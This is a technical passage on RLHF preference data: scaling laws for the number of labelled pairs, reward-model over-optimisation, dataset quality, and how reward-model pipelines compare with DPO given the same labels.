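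The table also can't show how many pairs each project needed. A team that trained on 270,000 pairs rarely reports how well its model would have done with half as many, and the largest datasets are large mainly because forum votes and AI judgements are cheap to collect. UltraMix gave better results than the larger Tulu 3 set, and Ivison and colleagues found that 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs gave better results than datasets of 500,000. To measure how much extra pairs help, researchers have to vary the number of pairs and keep everything else the same.

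### A scaling law for extra pairs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for this. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, which is how far the policy may move from the reference model. The gain in true reward then grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Only the smaller quantity counts. With a tight KL budget, extra labels are wasted because the policy may not move far enough to use them. With few labels, a larger budget brings no further gain and may lead to over-optimisation.

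The argument for this limit uses a simplified setting with a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each new prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the responses are suitable answers. The labels compare $M$ pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs does not know which prompt will come up. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is $\mu$.

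$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the new prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, and choosing one of those gives a reward of $\mu$ on average. The best the policy can do is therefore to pick the suitable response with the highest reward in the dataset, and it could do that only if the labels revealed the rewards exactly.

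The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves slowly. On average it lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 draws, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. For large $m$, the best of $m$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which is where the square root of a logarithm comes from. The exact bound on the gain $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}.$$

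The KL budget imposes its own limit. A standard inequality bounds how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by a given KL divergence. For normally distributed rewards, it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive number $t$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The gain has to respect both limits, so the smaller one applies.

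For example, suppose one response in a thousand suits a given prompt ($p = 0.001$) and the KL budget is 5. The two limits then meet at about 74,000 comparisons. Below that number the labels are the constraint, and above it extra labels can't raise the bound unless the KL budget grows too. Nobody knows $p$ for real prompts, so a team can't use this calculation to set an actual budget, but it shows why a team that buys many more labels should also try letting its policy move further from the reference model.

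To show that a dataset can come close to the upper bound, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare each with every other. This needs no more than $M$ comparisons and reveals the full ranking, from which the policy picks the highest-ranked suitable response. Choosing from $\sqrt{2M}$ responses instead of $2M$ roughly halves the logarithm, so the gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ and $K$ are large. If labellers make random mistakes, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same rate of growth, although it may take more comparisons for that rate to appear.

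In the simplified world, the upper bound holds regardless of how the policy uses the labels, so it applies to DPO as well as the reward-model pipeline.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, which stands in for human judges. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

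The 1,000 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses to each prompt, which formed 300 pairs, with no response used twice. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. Every proxy trained for one pass over its training set.

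To measure the gain, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used best-of-N selection, in which the proxy scores $N$ responses and the highest-scoring one is kept. A larger $N$ optimises more strongly for the proxy's score. For each proxy, they recorded the gain in gold reward at the $N$ where it peaked, before over-optimisation reduced it.

They then fitted several curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to the results of ten proxies with 0.6 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the variation each curve explained.

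| $f(M)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The proposed curve also fitted well with larger proxies, with noisy labels, and with best-of-N replaced by a reweighting of the samples that approximates the optimal policy in the DPO derivation. Across all ten settings, $R^2$ ranged from 0.947 to 0.992.

Of the noisy labels, 33.6% differed from the gold reward model's preference. The earlier rough conversion from InstructGPT's agreement rate puts its labellers' error rate at about 16%. Random errors at about twice that rate did not change the shape of the curve.

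The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is much weaker than the evidence against the two faster-growing curves. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish the two logarithmic curves, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted very slightly better. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The choice makes little practical difference over one more tenfold increase. If both curves match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing to 3 million adds a further 30% of the improvement gained between those two points under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and 37% under $\log M$.

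### What the formula implies for a budget

The constants $a$ and $b$ in the fitted curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ depend on the models and the task, but the relative value of each increase in $M$ does not.

| Comparisons | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | $0.41b$ |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | $0.36b$ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | $0.32b$ |

The last increase takes 900,000 new comparisons, compared with 9,000 for the first, and yields about four fifths as much improvement. At 100,000 comparisons, one more adds about 1/130 as much improvement as it did at 1,000. Going from 600 to 30,000 comparisons gives two thirds of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000.

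The return on each extra label falls quickly, but the total gain keeps rising slowly. A company with millions of users may reasonably pay for another $0.32b$. Once a small team has tens of thousands of good pairs, it would usually do better to spend the money on something else, though that depends on $b$, which it can learn only from its own experiments.

The formula also has limits. The labels came from a model, whose preferences another model may learn more easily than those of a mixed group of people. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the largest set covered only 1,000 prompts. A typical preference dataset has one or a few pairs per prompt, and its curve could be steeper because each new pair brings a new prompt.

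Aouad and colleagues also chose all their pairs in advance. Choosing new pairs based on what the model has already learned may require far fewer labels. One online method, covered in a later section, reportedly needed only a tenth as many. Finally, the researchers selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

The lack of policy training matters because reinforcement learning may capture only part of the gain. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-N selection with PPO on mathematics, science and coding problems, using reward models and policies trained from GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Best-of-N kept improving substantially as $N$ grew, but PPO improved much less with the same number of sampled responses per prompt. If that pattern is general, a curve measured with best-of-N overestimates how much extra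 labels will improve a trained policy.

### The smallest useful dataset

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiments that Aouad and colleagues built on. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, and their proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% for testing.

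With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models hardly improved on chance, whatever their size. Above that number, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues say that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the set-up.

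The threshold is probably not universal either. Aouad and colleagues' curve starts at 600 comparisons and has no obvious flat stretch before 2,000. Their proxies started from much newer language models, which may already represent most of what separates a good response from a bad one. Still, 2,000 is a sensible lower limit for a pilot, because a disappointing result from 500 pairs may be a very poor predictor of the result from 5,000.

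Gao and colleagues found that training for four passes over the same comparisons, instead of one, did not change the gold score after optimisation, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Ouyang and colleagues' trouble with overfitting is consistent with this.

More pairs also let a policy move further before over-optimisation sets in. Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and find that the gold reward follows

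$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss. The gold reward rises with $d$ at first, then falls once the subtracted term grows faster than the positive term, even as the proxy's score keeps rising.

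In an invented example using best-of-N with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, with a gain of 1. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of 16. If a better proxy lowers $\beta$ to 0.2, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 6.25, where the gain is 1.25. The team gets the full improvement only if it lets the policy move that far, so a fair comparison of dataset sizes has to find the best stopping point for each size.

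Gao and colleagues saw higher gold scores and less over-optimisation with more data, but they could not find a simple rule linking $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling only the height of the peak.

Direct training has a similar peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula deserves little weight. A DPO run can therefore go on too long, and evaluating only the final checkpoint may make a dataset look worse than it is.

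### New prompts or more responses

A fixed labelling budget can cover many prompts with one pair each or fewer prompts with several pairs each. Hou and colleagues found that adding prompts and adding responses to the same prompts both improved their reward models in best-of-N tests, but adding prompts worked better. About 40% of their data was general conversation and the rest was mathematics and code, where a response often has a definite right answer. The result may therefore be less reliable for purely conversational data, but it is consistent with the overlap between pairs discussed earlier for rankings.

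Hou and colleagues found that PPO improved the policy markedly at first, but training on more prompts then added only marginal gains, even though the reward-model scores kept rising. They recommend collecting as many varied labelled pairs as possible for the reward model, but a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

### Abilities that improve with more pairs

An average across test sets can hide large differences in how results on each one change with extra data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair was two answers to the same question, and the answer with more net votes counted as chosen. They tracked the loss on 12 test sets as training progressed to about 15 million pairs.

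The loss fell steadily for models of every size on tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as fluent answers with an inserted error. On tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two tests and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none. Collecting more pairs may therefore not improve a small reward model on skills that it is too small to judge.

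The loss soon levelled off or even rose on tests of subjective preference, which used choices by Chatbot Arena users, Nvidia's trained annotators and GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict of taste, because their models relied less on length and formatting as training continued, while Arena users and GPT-4 often reward both. Correcting for style improved the larger models' results on the Arena and GPT-4 tests but barely changed the results for the trained annotators, and the lack of improvement with more data remained unexplained.

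This result and Aouad and colleagues' curve can both hold, because only Aouad and colleagues took the training labels and the final scores from the same source. In their experiment, one gold reward model supplied both, so every new pair gave more information about how that model would score the results. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, forum voters supplied the training labels and other people or models supplied the tests. More votes from StackExchange can't establish what a company's own customers like, so labels from those customers might keep helping long after extra forum votes have stopped doing so.

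The best number of training pairs also depended on the benchmark. When the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among 256 responses to each prompt, results on AlpacaEval peaked at about 600,000 pairs, while those on Arena-Hard kept improving until about 10 million. Conciseness is a criterion in Arena-Hard's instructions to its AI judge but not in AlpacaEval's.

Forum votes were more useful as preparation for training on ordinary preference data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting from either the plain language model or a version already trained on forum votes. The table shows Arena-Hard scores when each reward model picked the best of 64 responses.

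| Preference dataset | Pairs | Without forum training | With forum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| RLHFlow, a mixture of public data | 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

A model with forum training and 7,000 pairs from trained annotators did better than one with 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and no forum training. The datasets differ in much more than size, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of adding more pairs. Even so, a team with a small labelling budget should probably start from an existing reward model rather than a plain language model.

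### Why a larger pile of pairs can fail

Reward models trained on the same number of pairs can perform very differently depending on where the pairs come from. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues trained three models, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. The StackExchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response. The Reddit model scored 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0.

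Liu and colleagues started from a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen seed set. Adding 12 million public pairs without checking the labels did not improve it. When they checked and filtered the pairs first, the model improved as the dataset grew. In a separate run on the curated data, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion, after training on only about 290,000 pairs.

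In the first round of the process, filtering with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than plain AI filtering.

The way annotators worked also affected the score, which was 71.0 for the seed model. It rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and what a good answer should contain. It reached 74.2 when they followed a full protocol and could use search engines, run code and consult AI models. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for unrelated reasons, which makes the smallest gain doubtful but is too little to explain the largest. A team may therefore gain more by paying annotators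 to spend ten minutes labelling one pair carefully than by paying them to label ten pairs in the same time.

Bad labels did a lot of damage here, yet Aouad and colleagues' curve held with a third of the labels wrong, probably because the errors in their labels were random and fell mostly on close pairs, so they tended to cancel out. An AI judge that favours long answers makes the same mistake repeatedly, so collecting more of its labels reinforces that mistake in the reward model.

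### Small and curated datasets for DPO

There is less systematic evidence on dataset size for DPO. Djuhera and colleagues provide some by comparing five public datasets using the same models and training settings. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some disagreements must be the reward model's errors, but disagreement is common enough to justify filtering.

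Their first filter removed duplicates and kept pairs in which the prompt was well written and the reward model scored the chosen response reasonably high and above the rejected one. This left 170,000 pairs. They later added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 that involved reasoning or requests for information. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks for two of the eight models they trained.

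| DPO data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tulu 3 | About 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more reasoning and information requests | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The first version matched or beat Tulu 3's data on average with 37% fewer pairs, but models trained on it were worse at following instructions and coding because the filter had removed too many useful examples of some tasks. Adding 20,000 well-chosen pairs more than made up for this, and the final version beat Tulu 3's data on all eight models. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and code, so the gains may not carry over to what people prefer in conversation.

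UltraMix reduces the amount of training data but not necessarily the amount of labelling, because Djuhera and colleagues needed all five datasets before they could discard most of the data. A team that pays for every label saves money only by filtering before labelling, for example by removing badly written prompts, dropping duplicates and balancing the tasks.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with preference sets of 65 to 325 pairs. They also trained it to detect paraphrases, where preference training with 283,000 examples raised accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05%. They describe the benefits of preference training across both tasks as small. The model is tiny by current standards and their version of the DPO loss leaves out the reference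 model, so these results provide little evidence of how a few hundred pairs would affect a modern chat model.

### Deciding whether to buy more

A team can estimate its own learning curve before ordering more labels. It can use nested training sets, as Aouad and colleagues did, but with a trained policy and human or trusted AI judges instead of their gold reward model.

1. Set aside test prompts that appear nowhere in the training data. Split by prompt, because two pairs from one prompt would leak information from training into the test.
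2. Shuffle the remaining prompts once, keeping all pairs from a prompt together. Train on the first eighth, the first quarter, the first half and then everything, so that each set contains the smaller ones.
3. Start every run from the same model and use the same training recipe. Try several stopping points or KL penalties for each size, and choose the best on separate validation prompts.
4. Compare the resulting policies with one fixed opponent on the test prompts. Repeat the smaller runs with different shuffles to see how much of the difference is luck.
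5. Plot the win rate against the logarithm of the number of pairs, and extend the curve by one doubling.

A pilot of 16,000 pairs gives subsets of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, all at or above the threshold that Gao and colleagues found. If the win rates are 52.0%, 54.5%, 56.8% and 59.1%, the fitted $b$ is about 20 percentage points. Increasing the total to 32,000 pairs should then raise the win rate to about 61.3%, and increasing it to 64,000 should raise it to about 63.4%. A straight line against $\log M$ would forecast 61.5% and 63.8%, so the choice of curve hardly affects the decision. Four points are too few to support a forecast much beyond 64,000 pairs.

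The test set has to be large enough to detect such differences. With 500 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, as large as the expected gain from the next doubling of labelled pairs. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points. Using the same prompts for every policy makes comparisons more precise, because some of the random variation is then common to all of them.

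The accuracy of a reward model on held-out pairs is easier to measure than the win rate and makes a useful second curve. If accuracy rises while the win rate stays flat, the extra labels are improving the reward model but not the policy. A different KL penalty or fresher responses may then help more than additional labels. For DPO, accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor substitute for the win rate, because Tang and colleagues found that the two correlated only weakly.

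Separate curves for the main kinds of task are useful, since Wang and colleagues' results show how much they can differ. If coding is still improving and casual conversation is not, the next batch should consist mostly of coding prompts. A curve may also be flat because the labels are poor. Before deciding against collecting more data, the team can have careful annotators relabel a few hundred pairs and check how often they disagree with the original labels.

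The team can run a similar experiment to decide whether to collect more prompts or more responses per prompt. If it has several pairs for many of its prompts, it can train once on four pairs from each of 2,000 prompts and once on one pair from each of 8,000 prompts. Both runs use 8,000 pairs, so any clear difference in results comes from how the pairs are spread across prompts.

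## Which pipeline gets more from the same labelled pairs

The reward-model pipeline usually does somewhat better than direct preference optimisation when both use the same preference pairs, although in theory both can arrive at the same policy. In the most thorough equal-label comparison, its lead was smaller than the difference between a good dataset and a mediocre one.

### Why the results could be identical

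The reward-model loss and the DPO loss both fit Bradley-Terry probabilities to the same labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two pipelines end at the same policy under three conditions:

- The reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward.
- Every stage of training reaches its optimum.
- The policy network can represent the best policy.

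The proof holds even for small datasets. With only 100 pairs, both pipelines would still end at the same policy, although it might be a poor one.

Swamy and colleagues add an argument from information theory. All the information about what people prefer is in the labels, and a reward model trained on them can at best preserve it. When the reward model later scores new responses generated by the policy, no person judges them. On this view, the extra stage takes a lot of computation and can't add information. If it still helps, one of the conditions must fail in practice.

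### The equal-label experiment

Ivison and colleagues started from Tulu 2 13B, a chat model derived from Llama 2, and trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO on each of five datasets. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same labelled pairs that DPO used and took the prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of their UltraFeedback set. The Chatbot Arena set had 20,465 pairs.

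The scores below average six categories of skill, covering 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its lead was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, and it did better there on every dataset. It also led by 1.3 points in reasoning. Ivison and colleagues suggest this is because the PPO models were far more likely to write out their working before answering a mathematics problem.

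Two of the other averages depend heavily on a single dataset. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. The two were within 0.7 points on the other four datasets, with PPO ahead on StackExchange and behind on the rest. In truthfulness, PPO trailed by 2.5 points on average, mostly because it was 8 points behind on Nectar. It was 2.2 points ahead on UltraFeedback.

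A separate reward model can also be larger than the policy, an option that basic DPO lacks. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, the PPO policy's average score rose from 62.2 to 62.8. Its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%, while most other results barely changed.

UltraFeedback gave the best results of the five datasets in this experiment, and PPO's lead over DPO was as large on it as on any other. The scores therefore don't support the claim that DPO can match PPO when the data are good, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-training methods, cites the experiment as evidence for it.

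### What the lead is worth in labels

Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on the full versions of three of the datasets, which allows a rough estimate of how many more labelled pairs DPO would need to match PPO.

| Dataset | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, all pairs | Size of full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 500,000 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 158,530 |
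| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 180,099 |

In all three cases, DPO with the full dataset beat PPO with the smaller one. If DPO's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, it would have matched PPO's score at about 192,000 pairs on StackExchange, 84,000 on HH-RLHF and 91,000 on Nectar. DPO would therefore have needed between 1.4 and 3.2 times as many pairs as PPO to reach the same score.

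This estimate is very rough because it depends on differences of a few tenths of a point, which another training run could easily change. It also leaves out UltraFeedback, where PPO's lead was larger but there was no bigger version of the dataset to compare.

### Fourteen datasets compared

The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of pipeline. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they scored it in two ways.

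| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspect ratings | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | AI | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 57.2 |
| Orca | AI | 12,859 | 57.2 |
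| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |

A dataset's score correlates only weakly with the logarithm of its size, at about 0.25. HelpSteer did almost as well as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs. Both Chatbot Arena datasets made the model worse, largely because its safety score fell, from 91.8 to 58.1 with the 2024 data. Ivison and colleagues infer that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses.

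The two UltraFeedback rows are the most useful for someone designing a labelling task. Averaging ratings for separate aspects of quality, instead of using one overall rating, raised the score by 0.7 points. That equals PPO's average gain over DPO, and it needed no extra training.

Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback into subsets and concluded that accurate judgements matter more than having strong models write the responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds instead that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on that of the rejected ones. The two findings may be compatible, because a more accurate judge picks better responses from the same set.

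### A reward may be easier to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that judging a response is often easier than writing one. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to learn which choices at each step leave open good ways of continuing. In their maze example, learning the reward only requires recognising routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while learning the policy directly requires learning the best direction from every cell.

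If the true reward is simple, a reward model may learn it from few labels. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well on that reward, using computation instead of labels. DPO has to learn the policy, which is more complicated than the reward, directly from the labels.

To test this, they trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy on the human-labelled pairs with ordinary DPO. For the two-stage version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and made new pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. They then trained the policy on these new pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the two-stage policies' summaries. Using a reward model could even improve a policy that had already been through DPO on the same labels.

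Several simpler explanations don't fit the results. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, and nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage hardly changed the result. The two-stage method also improved on DPO when all the labelled responses came from the starting model, so its advantage didn't depend on a wide mixture of responses.

If their explanation is right, the gap should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. They first tested this with summaries of only two words, and the second stage added at most about one percentage point. They then replaced the preference judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. A model that has learned this reward must in effect have learned the person's summary, and could write that summary out. The second stage added nothing in this test.

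On ordinary summaries the two-stage method led by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, and the lead stayed roughly constant as the number of labelled pairs grew. The explanation implies that DPO should catch up with unlimited data, but this dataset was evidently far too small for that. The lead looks much bigger than the one Ivison and colleagues found, but theirs was an average over 11 benchmarks, which is on a different scale from a win rate on one task. The second stage here was an online form of DPO, so the experiment tests the value of a reward model and fresh responses, not PPO itself.

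### How the number of labels enters the theory

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculate how fast each pipeline improves with more labelled pairs in a simplified setting. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. They also assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both networks can represent the right answer, and that training finds the exact optimum.

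With $n$ pairs, the shortfall from the best achievable reward then scales as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for the reward-model pipeline,} \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO.}$$

These rates leave out constants, how well the pairs cover the features, and the reward each policy loses by staying near the reference model. The DPO rate also holds only once $n$ is large enough.

For a fixed $\beta$, DPO's shortfall is larger when there are few pairs but shrinks faster as the number of pairs $n$ grows. If the reward and the policy have the same number of features $d$, the two expressions are equal at $n = d/\beta^2$. With 100 features and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 10,000 pairs. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have fewer pairs than features, and in that range the reward model does better.

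A developer can also adjust $\beta$ to the size of the dataset. With the best $\beta$, DPO's shortfall is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so it needs $d_P/d_R$ times as many pairs to match the reward-model pipeline. If the policy needed four times as many features as the reward, DPO would need four times as many pairs, but nobody knows the real ratio for a chat model.

In the same analysis, DPO has an advantage when the reward model is too simple. If the reward model's best approximation to the true reward is off by up to $\epsilon$, the bound on the reward-model pipeline's shortfall includes a term of $2\epsilon$ that more labels cannot remove. DPO can avoid this term by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows, provided the policy can still represent the right answer.

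### When one of the models is too weak

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, extend the comparison beyond weighted sums. They assume unlimited labels and perfect training, so only the limits of the two networks matter.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
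| **Policy can't** | Reward-model pipeline at least as good | Either may win |

With a good reward model and a limited policy, reinforcement learning finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO fits the labels, and the policy that fits them best may not earn the most reward. With a poor reward model and a capable policy, the reward-model pipeline optimises the wrong reward, and DPO avoids this mistake. When both models are too weak but can represent exactly the same set of rewards, the two pipelines perform equally well.

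Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results matched the theory's predictions, including that DPO does better when the reward model is weak. But this test used online DPO, so it provides little evidence about how well each pipeline uses a fixed set of labels.

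The analysis may help explain why early reports were more favourable to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO with almost no tuning. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in one of those comparisons started from GPT-2 Large and was relatively weak.

They also examine learning from limited labels when the true reward depends on only a few features. In their example, the model writes two tokens, and just $k$ of $d$ features determine the reward for the first. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but a policy can't, because its choice of the first token must account for the likely second token, which brings the other features back in. The squared error in the learned reward scales as $k \log d / n$ for a suitable reward model and as $d/n$ for DPO.

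They cite an earlier measurement in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constants, the formula would then make each reward-model label worth 1.6 to 2.9 DPO labels. That is close to the estimate from Ivison and colleagues' scores, but probably by coincidence. The fast rate requires an estimator that directly limits the number of features and is generally impractical to compute. The practical alternative has a guaranteed error that falls only as $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is worse than DPO's rate once $n$ is large, and ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator.

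Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, once as a reward model and once with DPO, and compared how well each version judged responses. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model did better than the DPO model, on both general quality and safety labels.

### Responses that no pair covers

DPO compares only the two responses in each pair, so it has little control over the probabilities of other responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses, where the reference model gives the third zero probability. DPO can reach its minimum loss with a policy that gives the third response a probability of 0.9. PPO can't learn this policy because the KL penalty would be infinite.

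That example requires DPO to make a very large error on the two responses it was trained on. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tiny error is enough. Suppose the best policy gives the first two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, $\beta = 0.1$, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both. Their probabilities fall to about 0.72 and 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 goes to the third response. The difference between the first two implicit rewards is still exactly right, so the DPO loss is the same as for the best policy.

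Song and colleagues formalise this in two guarantees. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that the learned reward has a small average squared error $\epsilon$ on responses from the reference model. DPO's shortfall is then at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability above its value under the reference model. If the reference model gives some response a log-probability of −40, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. If it gives some response zero probability, DPO has no guarantee.

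For the reward-model pipeline, the constant covers only policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. If scores stay between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is 20. This pipeline's constant is never larger than DPO's and may be far smaller, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can still be exponentially large.

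The reward-model pipeline has this protection because it measures the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. DPO can gain some of this protection by sampling responses from its own policy, as in Song and colleagues' HyPO method, which a later section covers. A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so the infinite penalty in these examples is an idealisation. In practice, a DPO policy may drift towards unusual responses that nobody has judged.

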